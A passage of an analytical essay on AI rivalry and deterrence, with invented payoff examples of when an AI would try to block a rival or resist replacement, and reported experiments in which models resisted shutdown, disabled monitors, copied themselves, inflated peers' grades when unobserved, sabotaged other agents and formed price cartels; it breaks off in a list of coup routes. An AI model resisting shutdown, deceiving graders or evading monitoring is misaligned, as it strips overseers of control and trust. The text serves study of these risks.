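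The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that a very powerful system would save only a negligible share of its resources by killing humans. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Even a faint preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for the system to spare them.

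Christiano was more worried about weak systems, which might be unable to control people in any gentler way, and about conflict between several AI systems. In a war between near equals, a system that developed a few days faster could end up with a much larger share of everything, and to gain those days it might take what people need to survive. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead more easily than Christiano does. They disagree largely about how quickly one system could pull ahead.

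### When would an attempt be worth the risk?

Even if a system would be better off without a rival, an attempt to prevent one could fail. Suppose the outcome is worth 100 to the system if no rival appears and 40 if one does, and the chance of a rival is one half. Tolerating the risk is then worth 70 on average. Suppose also that if the system tries to block the rival and fails, its developer shuts it down and the outcome is worth 0. An attempt with a 60% chance of success is then worth only 60 on average, so the system would do better not to try. Trying is the better choice only if the chance of success exceeds 70%.

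The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which facts matter most.

| Situation | Value of tolerating the risk | Value if blocking succeeds | Value if blocking fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70 | 100 | 0 | 70% |
| A bargain makes the goal worth 50 beside a rival | 75 | 100 | 0 | 75% |
| A limited goal is worth 95 beside a rival | 97.5 | 100 | 0 | 97.5% |
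| The system's horizon is short, with a 5% chance of a rival in that time | 97 | 100 | 0 | 97% |
| Other rivals already exist | 37 | 40 | 0 | 92.5% |
| Copies carry on with the goal if one is shut down | 70 | 100 | 50 | 40% |
| A replacement is certain, and the goal is worth 10 afterwards | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

The presence of other AI systems can make a system more or less likely to try to stop new rivals. If rivals with other goals already exist, the system must share the world with them anyway. In the table, its goal is worth 40 now and would be worth 34 if another rival arrived. It would be risking everything to save only 6, and it would prefer that one of the others take the risk. Copies with the same goal have the opposite effect, because the goal survives if the developer shuts down only one of them. If the developer would shut down all the copies, the required chance goes back to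 70%.

A system that expects to be replaced has much less to lose. In the last row, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify acting, so a system that would tolerate an uncertain future competitor might still resist a definite replacement. The penalty for failure matters just as much. If nobody noticed failed attempts and the system could carry on as before, even a tiny chance of success would be worth taking. Monitoring therefore reduces both the chance of success and the incentive to try.

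The system might also do better to wait. If it does nothing until a rival appears, it gets 100 half the time without taking any risk. An early attempt with an 80% chance of success is worth 80, but waiting is worth more if the system's chance of stopping an actual rival would still be above 60%. Early action makes sense if rivals become much harder to stop once they exist, as could happen with a superintelligence that can copy itself widely. This is less likely with a commercial model whose operator can switch it off.

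### Systems without such goals

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that capable systems need the kind of goals the first premise requires. A system that always maximized a single measure of success would have reason to control almost everything, but a system can reliably bring about a result without looking for every possible way to do so. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. None of the rules would lead it to think about improving itself, and presumably none would lead it to think about competing robots.

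Grace also doubts that the market will favour systems that pursue a goal relentlessly. Customers want a system that gets things done but is also predictable, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways. Systems may face some pressure to pursue their goals more consistently, but Grace points out that nobody has measured how strong that pressure is or how much consistency would be dangerous.

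Companies now sell agents that work for hours and find ways around obstacles. Chin argues that the persistence that makes an agent useful on a long project can turn into resistance to correction if the agent treats a person's intervention as another obstacle. These agents make Grace's point weaker than it was in 2022, but they don't refute it, because an agent can be very persistent within one project and have no aims beyond it (the short-horizon case in the table).

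Bostrom argued that even an AI system with a limited goal can be unsafe. A system told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. But each further check would add almost nothing to its confidence, so it might take more resources if it could do so safely but would have little reason to risk being shut down for them.

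Grace also questions whether an AI's values would be very far from ours. People with different values still live together, so some difference must be tolerable, though it is unclear how much. The same reasoning applies to two AI systems. If developers trained them on similar data for similar purposes, each might do nearly as well by the other's standards as by its own, in which case a new system would hardly be a rival to the existing one.

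### Bargains, mergers and legal rights

If each of the two systems in the original example gets 40 and one alone would get 100, coexistence wastes 20, perhaps because they guard against each other. An agreement that saved the 20 would give each of them 50. They could also merge by building a joint successor whose goal was a weighted mix of theirs, and then neither would have a rival to guard against.

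The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why two sides may fight even when a bargain would leave both better off. One reason is that a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms. Suppose an older and a newer AI system are competing for something worth 100. The older system would win a fight with 90% probability today but only 50% next year, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A fight today is therefore worth 80 to the older system. The newer system can offer it 80 to keep the peace, but next year a fight would be worth 40 to each, so the newer system could insist on at least 40 and leave the older one no more than 60. If the older system foresees this, it will fight now.

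AI systems might solve this problem better than governments do. They could in principle inspect each other's parameters to check that a promise was sincere, or hand control to a third system they had designed together. But nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its parameters reliably enough to check a promise this way, and a system might have hidden copies that the other never saw.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think that under current law, AI systems and people may each have reason to attack the other first. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then gain from trade year after year, and an attacker would lose those gains.

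The same reasoning could apply to two AI systems. If trade made the goal in the example worth 70 even with a rival present, an attempt to block the rival would need an 85% chance of success to be worthwhile. But this would work only if courts could enforce judgments against a system strong enough to threaten others. A system that owned property could also keep rivals out by outbidding them for chips, as a company can. These rights would do little for a model whose developer wanted to retire it, unless they guaranteed that it could keep running or that someone would carry on its work.

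### Why a system might not build its own successor

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses economic theory to argue that a capable AI may refuse to create a more powerful one. Gans starts from an economy in which stronger agents can take resources from weaker ones. In that economy, an AI that wants to make paperclips and can always use more resources will take everything if it is stronger than everyone else.

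But the AI starts out weak and must first gain power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks, and that to gain power it needs a specialist in gaining power. This puts the paperclip AI in the same position as the people who built it. The specialist would have different interests, a use for the paperclip AI's resources and the strength to take them. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it doesn't switch the specialist on. It will still switch on research specialists, because in the model they have no power to take anything.

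If Gans is right, such AIs stay too weak to seize resources and have to trade for them, so people are no worse off. Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give the specialist a goal of handing over all its resources and then stopping. The specialist could never be sure its job was finished, so it might keep them in case it needed more power.

The result depends on the successor being almost certain to cheat. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips with its current resources, and a power specialist could gather enough resources to make 10,000. If there is more than a 1% chance that the specialist will hand everything over, an AI that cares only about the expected number of paperclips will switch it on. A more cautious AI, or one with a more limited goal, might still refuse.

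Gans's other main assumption is that an AI can't improve itself while remaining the same agent. If an AI could become more powerful while keeping its original goal, it would have no successor to fear. Gans leaves open whether that is possible and presents the paper as a set of conditions for reassurance more than "a call for complacency."

Developers currently decide whether to build successors to their models, and they increasingly use those models to help. If a system would refuse to build a successor because it couldn't control it, as Gans argues, it would also have a reason to stop its developer from building one. It might do so by deliberately making mistakes in research, which would be much harder to notice than a refusal.

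### Models that learn they will be replaced

Experiments on current models show how these models treat other systems when their own tasks or survival are at stake, though they can't show what a superintelligence would do. In the test that most closely matches the argument, a model learns that another model will replace it.

Apollo Research ran such a test on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The researchers told o1 to pursue a goal strongly and let it find messages about its poor performance and upcoming replacement. Chin reports that it tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement in about 2% of runs. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of runs, and in less than 1% when the researchers removed that instruction. Apollo designed the tests to find out whether o1 could scheme, so the rates don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

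Palisade Research found much higher rates in 2025 when it tested how models respond to shutdown with no rival involved. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it was not instructed to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. In a later round with stronger instructions, xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. Several models also resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again.

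Such behaviour has at least two possible explanations. A model may reason that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off, as Omohundro's argument predicts. Palisade suggested another, that training had rewarded models for correct answers and so taught them to get around obstacles, including instructions. Both would lead a model to resist shutdown during a task, but only the first gives it a reason to care about a future rival that hasn't got in its way.

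Training can also directly produce opposition to replacement. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on short examples in which an assistant defended its own continued operation. Researchers tested the model in conversations of up to eight turns about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a second model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one conversation, the model was a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. It scored 8 for arguing openly that it should be kept, though it neither refused to cooperate nor deceived anyone.

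The effect was strongest when the training examples gave the assistant a personal stake. A milder version of the examples still included recommendations to keep the assistant, but the only reasons given were practical losses, such as unfinished work. So a model that argues against its replacement may just be imitating its training data. For ordinary models, that data includes a lot of fiction about computers that don't want to be switched off.

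Arguing is also very different from sabotage. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists behaviour that would count as real resistance to a successor, such as disrupting its deployment or producing work designed to make it look worse. Such work would be easy to miss because developers already use models to grade other models.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers tended to protect other models. The researchers gave each model a task that would lead to another model's shutdown and told it about its past dealings with that model, but never asked it to protect the other model.

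*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional company told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another model. In another scenario, the model had to grade a second model's performance. According to Fortune (2026), some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. Others secretly saved a copy of the threatened model.

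All eight models protected other models in some form, at rates of up to 99%. The highest rate occurred when the other model had been cooperative, but models also protected some that they had identified as uncooperative. They were more likely to preserve themselves when another model was present.

This result doesn't fit the simple version of the rivalry argument, in which a model that treated every other capable system as a future competitor would have a reason to follow an order to shut one down. However, the models in the test were not competing for anything, so the third premise did not apply. The researchers suggested to Fortune that models may be imitating human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either could make conflict between AI systems less likely, but could also help them cooperate against the people supervising them.

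### Models with incompatible tasks

Conflict was common when another agent obstructed a model's task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test that researchers based on behaviour they had seen in real use. They gave three copies of the same model access to one piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

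Every model tested soon concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents stopped one another's programs, blocked one another's accounts and disguised their own code so that the others would leave it alone. The runs could then end in four ways:

- one agent locked the others out by force
- all but one gave up
- all of them agreed to a truce
- the conflict was still unsettled after four hours

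Most runs with the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents cleaned up the damage, explained their instructions to one another and asked a person to decide. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage*, the test also covered Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

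The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs it first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster.

Sabotage was far more attractive in this set-up than in the worked example. The software could be in only one language, so an agent that tolerated the others was likely to fail completely, and nobody had told the agents that they would be shut down for fighting. Many runs still ended in a truce, which is good evidence that bargaining can work between current models. But the agents were identical copies with no stake in the result beyond their instructions. Two systems that wanted different things for themselves would find it harder to let a person decide.

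Scarcity can also lead AI agents to attack one another. The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) needed energy to survive in a simulated world, and could share with one another or attack. With plenty of energy nearby, one agent left its neighbours alone and considered cooperating with them. When energy was very scarce, some models attacked frequently.

### Models competing in a market

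Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has made models compete as businesses in its Vending-Bench Arena. Each model runs its own vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as possible. The models can email suppliers and one another.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices and steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers. The second tactic is a clear case of raising rivals' costs. Claude Fable 5 planned to control a competitor's prices by turning it into a dependent wholesale customer. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

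In later tests, agreements didn't always last. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for an OpenAI model and one for Moonshot's Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Claude also recognised that fixing prices might break American antitrust law, then proposed similar arrangements anyway.

Firms in a cartel coexist with their competitors, so most of this behavior is closer to accommodated entry than to deterrence. That fits the models' incentives, because the competitors were already in the market and a model had no obvious way to remove them. The supplier and wholesale schemes are more relevant to stopping rivals, since they would have kept a competitor weak.

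Anthropic found similar collusion in a simpler game in which three to eight agents sold the same product at the same cost. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private talks, they still matched one another's prices by watching a public list.

Pricing behaviour depends heavily on instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents running DeepSeek-R1 and told to be patient set prices 22% above the study's benchmark. Agents on a newer closed model set them 57% above it. When the researchers told two patient agents not to collude, prices ended up 29% below the benchmark. Since one instruction was enough to reverse the high prices, they probably did not reflect any deep aim.

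Training also affects how models behave. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour found in those models. Opus 4.8 also made less money than they did. Fable 5, released less than two weeks later, behaved more like the earlier models again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models behave badly if their training rewarded it, and that they rationalise it. If so, developers could reduce such behaviour through training, but their models may then perform less well commercially.

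### Instructions, developers' rules and the system's own aims

A model that harms a rival may be following its instructions, obeying its developer or pursuing an aim of its own. In the market tests, the instruction to make money is enough to explain most of what happened. In the software test, the agents sabotaged one another because they kept undoing one another's work. None of these tests shows that a model would harm a system that didn't affect its task.

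Some tests push models towards rivalry much more openly. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in five scenarios of "malicious competition", with 20 cases in each. In one scenario, an agent is short of memory on a shared computer and can get more by shutting down a competing agent. Its instructions describe shutdowns and fights over resources as normal in that environment. In the case the paper describes, Gemini 3 Pro shut down the other agent. This is weak evidence of an aim independent of the instructions, because they practically suggested the shutdown.

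The same work does give some evidence that models differ in lasting ways. Huang and colleagues used separate tests to score each model on its motives, dangerous capabilities and ability to avoid monitoring. They then compared the combined scores with how often models completed the harmful act without the monitor noticing. The correlation in the competition scenarios was 0.55, so the scores accounted for about 30% of the variation. But a model could score highly because it was capable or hard to monitor. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that any model had a stable wish to defeat competitors.

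A stable aim should persist when the instructions change, appear without any suggestion, and lead a model to give up some success at its assigned task. The peer-preservation results come closest to meeting these conditions, since nobody asked the models to protect other AI systems and doing so went against their orders. The best evidence for an unassigned aim therefore shows models protecting other AI systems rather than stopping them. A direct test of rivalry would give a model an easy way to harm a competing system that had no effect on its task, then compare this with how the model treated unrelated software.

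An AI system that is obeying its developer can look as if it is trying to stop rivals for its own reasons. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's help with frontier AI development come from separate classifiers, so they aren't evidence of the model's own aims. Anthropic could test for an independent aim by removing the classifiers and giving the model identical research tasks, some labelled as work for Anthropic and some as work for a competitor. If the model did worse work for the competitor, it might only have learned in training to favour Anthropic, so the researchers would also need to see how it treated a successor that Anthropic was building.

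## Does blocking rivals make AI safer?

Anthropic's safety reason for limiting Fable 5 was that the model might speed up developers with weaker safeguards. A more general argument is that any race makes developers careless, so fewer rivals should mean less risk. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would leave less time to learn how to control advanced AI, take resources away from that work, and favour the developers most willing to skip it.

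### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turns this argument into a model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the result is a disaster.

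The number µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. Hostility, e, measures how much teams mind losing to one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, so at e = 1 losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. If a leader is 0.3 ahead, with e = 1, and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by going just below 0.2, and it would rather have a 20% chance of success than lose. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could win only by taking no precautions. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the leader could keep its safety level as high as 0.6.

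The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
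| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a lot, hostility is moderate and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins when five compete.

The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's positions, because a team that doesn't know its own position can't tell when cutting corners would let it win. Sharing what each team knows about itself increases the risk when skill is important, since the top two teams may discover that they are nearly tied. Sharing reduces the risk when skill matters little and hostility between teams is moderate.

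The danger of shared information depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) presents a model in which luck also affects who wins. In that model, sharing information often lowers the risk, because teams that know they are far apart compete less intensely.

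Blocking a rival may also make it more hostile, which could cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. With µ = 1 and all capabilities known, the risk stays at 67% when the number of teams falls from five to two and hostility (e) rises from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge or run joint projects, which would reduce the number of teams without adding hostility.

### Could one rival be worse than several?

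*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. It is 6% for an industry under a common speed limit, and the model's formula implies that a developer with no rivals would go just as slowly. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition to match the speed in that scenario, so these figures are not forecasts.

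*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. But in an earlier model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a lone developer is safest and two rivals are the most reckless, at least when the prize for winning is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. The pressure to loosen safeguards is then roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This fraction falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.16 for five because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a larger field.

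The models differ in how much of the danger each developer takes into account. In Gan's model, a developer counts only its own share, which shrinks as others join. In Polborn's, the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone, so a developer considering becoming the least careful must count the whole increase in risk. If Polborn is right, a leader that shuts out three of its four rivals makes the race more dangerous, and the race becomes safe only if the leader shuts out the fourth too.

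Raising rivals' costs without driving them out could also backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few firms, giving each more resources can lower the risk. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that firms with more to spend can afford safety work alongside new capabilities. A leader that made chips scarcer for its one or two remaining rivals would leave them with fewer resources.

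### Choosing when to release a model

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) considers two firms that each decide when to release a model. The model improves with time, but more and more slowly, and it would do less harm as its quality rises. Quality and harm both run from 0 to 1. In the main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market.

| Who decides | Release time | Quality | Harm |
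|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing firms | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Two competing firms | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| One firm without rivals | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| A planner who counts the harm | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.005 |

Competing firms release early because they fear a rival will release first and take most of the market. A firm without rivals still releases slightly too early, because it ignores the harm to others.

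The lone firm does so well because Qi assumes that waiting makes a model both better and safer, so a firm that waits for quality also gets a safer model without extra work. If safety took separate work that customers didn't notice, a firm without rivals would have little reason to do it.

Qi also has both competing firms release at 0.38, which doesn't follow from these numbers. If one firm releases at 0.38, the other earns 40% more by waiting until 2.40 than by releasing at the same time. More likely, one firm would release early and the other late, which still exposes the public to the early model.

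### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes and any AI race. A provider decides how much safety training to do and then bargains over fees with several competing businesses, which can add safety training of their own. The businesses pay for any accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model.

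Suppose a provider's safety work would save each of ten businesses $1 million, and the provider can recover half of that through higher fees. The provider will do the work only if it costs less than $5 million. Because the industry would gain from work costing up to $10 million, the provider underinvests in safety.

A possible second provider or open-weight alternative lowers the fees, but the first provider invests as much in safety as before because the safety work still adds $5 million to whatever it would otherwise earn. However, businesses that actually switch to the open model lose the provider's safety work and generally end up with less safety overall.

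Competition can still go too far if it keeps the provider from recovering its costs. When an entrant is ready to match the provider's safety work, the provider makes a profit only if enough businesses share the cost. With a flat subscription fee and half the gains from each deal, it needs at least three businesses.

In this model, blocking rivals raises the provider's profit but usually doesn't improve safety. The result is different in the racing models because being first brings a large reward and the harm falls on everyone. A buyer can refuse to pay for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but no buyer's fee reflects the full harm of a catastrophe. Both kinds of harm exist in the real market, so blocking rivals could reduce the risk of catastrophe without affecting everyday errors.

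### What could go wrong with a protected leader

A leader whose customers can't leave may have less reason to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives some reason to doubt this, because a provider with more bargaining power keeps more of the savings from safety work and so does more safety work. But that applies only to failures that customers notice and pay for. For other kinds of harm, competition from a safer rival may be one of the few commercial pressures on a leader, and blocking that rival would remove the pressure.

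Another objection is that if everyone uses one model, any flaw in it affects everyone. Suppose any model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If all hospitals use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are affected. If half use one model and half another, and the flaws are independent, that chance falls to 1%, though there is an 18% chance that half are affected. The average number of affected hospitals is the same, but two models are much safer if unaffected hospitals can take patients from affected ones.

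But one model is safer than two if a single flaw in any model is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by letting someone build a weapon. If each model has an independent 10% chance of such a flaw, two models have a 19% chance of at least one. So the argument from shared flaws is strong for services that can back each other up, but weak for the dangers that most concern Anthropic. It is also weaker when the second model is distilled from the first, because both may have the same flaws.

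A filter against frontier AI development can also block some safety research, because safety researchers train and modify models too. Anthropic allowed an exception for safety evaluation when it cut off OpenAI's access, and METR has had deep access to Anthropic, so a developer can restrict competitors and still admit outside researchers. But the developer then chooses who examines its models, and researchers it doesn't choose may have to work with open-weight models.

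Rivals that expect to be shut out may also hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two hostile teams (e = 1) each know only their own capability, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, while one with a capability of 0.5 chooses only 0.25. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency in a behavioural experiment, where risky steps sped up progress but built up danger for whoever took them. States could respond in worse ways than hurrying, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* predicts mutual sabotage by the United States and China.

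In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a losing team's haste does no harm because only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues drop that assumption and find that the risk rises the more the loser's safety matters. Their version seems closer to today's market, where several developers have capable models at once. A blocked rival might give up instead of rushing, as in the patent races Fudenberg and colleagues studied, but Chinese developers have faced export controls for years and have not given up.

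### Having a lead, using it and defending it

Arguments for blocking rivals on safety grounds often fail to distinguish between having a lead, using it to take more care, and blocking others to keep it. A developer can have a lead without using it to take more care, and can use it that way without blocking others.

A developer with a lead gives up less by being cautious. The model seems to imply that a faster firm would release later than two equal firms would, although Qi says it would release even earlier. A rival that develops at half the leader's speed wouldn't want to release first until about 0.62, so the leader can safely wait until then instead of releasing at 0.38. Its AI would then do about 0.29 units of harm instead of 0.47.

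The effect of a delay depends on its length and on which developers take part. In Gan's scenario, if all three developers halve the share of computing they spend on capability research, they arrive about four months later and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. A twelve-month delay would lower it to 47%. If the leader alone delayed by four months, the chance would fall only to about 72%. Four months is also roughly the entire lead that closed models have over open-weight ones on some measures.

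A leading developer may decide that caution isn't worth losing its lead. Qi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that pausing alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. Gan estimates that pausing alone would help somewhat. If one of three developers nearly stopped capability research, the other two would cut theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. But that reduction is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three, and the developer that stopped would bear most of the burden.

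Blocking rivals gives the leader more time, but this makes AI safer only if the leader uses the time for safety. It could instead use it to extend its lead or raise prices. There are also ways to ease a race without blocking anyone. The University of Chicago reports that in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down if one firm credibly commits to slowing down.

Gan even finds that complete openness would work. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so all would slow to the common limit. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so the effect would be much weaker. Still, concern about racing isn't by itself a reason to prefer secrecy to openness.

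### Testing the argument from weaker safeguards

Whether restricting developers with weaker safeguards lowers total risk depends on how they respond and on what the leader does.

In this example, a leader's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A less careful rival has an 80% chance of building a comparable system, which would have a 20% chance of causing one. The numbers are invented, and the table treats the two dangers as independent.

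| What happens | Leader's risk | Chance that the rival succeeds | Risk from the rival's system if it does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5% | 80% | 20% | 20.2% |
| The restriction holds the rival back | 5% | 70% | 20% | 18.3% |
| The rival also cuts corners to catch up | 5% | 70% | 25% | 21.6% |
| The rival cuts corners, but the leader uses the time for safety | 3% | 70% | 25% | 20.0% |
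| The rival doesn't cut corners, but the leader becomes less careful | 8% | 70% | 20% | 20.9% |

The restriction achieves little unless the rival is less careful than the leader. If the rival's system were as safe as the leader's, holding it back would lower the total risk only from 8.8% to 8.3%. If the rival were safer and would have drawn customers away from the leader, blocking it could raise the total risk.

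The restriction also has to slow the rival down, and Fable 5's limit probably had only a small effect. If it lowered the rival's chance of success from 80% to 79%, total risk would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. The rival would cancel that reduction if it cut corners and raised its own system's risk from 20% to 20.3%.

Anthropic could strengthen its argument by exempting developers that pass an independent audit of their safeguards. The restriction would then apply to the developers it is meant for and give them a reason to improve. If the prospect of access led the rival in the example to cut its system's risk from 20% to 15%, the total risk would be 16.4% even with the rival's chance of success back at 80%, lower than in any row of the table.

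## What happens to power if deterrence succeeds?

A developer that kept every rival out would gain power over anyone else only if it then turned its profits into more computing than others could afford, made businesses and governments depend on its models, and used that dependence to get its way politically. At the extreme, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage. There is some evidence for the early steps but almost none for the last.

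### From market leader to political power

In the economic models, successful deterrence would let a leader raise its prices and buy more computing with the proceeds. So far that is only a prediction. The leaders don't yet have monopoly profits to invest, since even Anthropic spent more than it earned in the first nine months of 2026.

Dependence on AI in general is easier to document. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. But a single developer has little hold over a power company that can change suppliers in a week. The US Defense Department also has several suppliers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions the department's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

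Satellite internet shows what can happen when a government has only one good supplier. In 2022 Ukraine's armed forces relied on SpaceX's Starlink service, and Elon Musk refused a request to extend it to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. His reason, to keep SpaceX out of a major act of war, was defensible, but a private company still made the decision.

Developers also try to influence policy directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Zuckerberg may believe this, and Meta would also profit from those actions. Such appeals are easy to find, but it is hard to show that a government acted because of them.

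Private companies have ruled territory before. In the early nineteenth century the British East India Company had an army of about 260,000 and governed much of India. But it had a royal charter, it needed decades of war to gain that power, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. No AI developer has an army, so the remaining steps depend on what AI might make possible.

### Could a lead become decisive?

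Under Patell and Guest's demanding definition, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage can get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. To have such an advantage over a nuclear-armed state, the holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a bearable level. That might mean finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or building a missile defence that let nothing through. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Other sceptics expect espionage to erase any lead. Patell and Guest themselves say it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible.

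Current leads also look too short. The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead when AI systems take over all its research and make progress ten times faster. By the time the follower automates its research, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The follower is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability is ten times larger. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the gap would be equivalent to six months of progress at the old pace.

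The leader may not be able to do much in those three months, because new weapons need factories and testing as well as designs. Cyberattacks and propaganda need much less, so they are more plausible routes to a sudden advantage.

### How a small group could seize power

People inside a leading company or government could also use AI to take over their own country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start from the fact that coups have always needed many people's cooperation. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders, and parliament voted the decree down within hours. AI systems that could replace those people would remove this obstacle. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways it could happen:

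- A head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that openly obey that one person.
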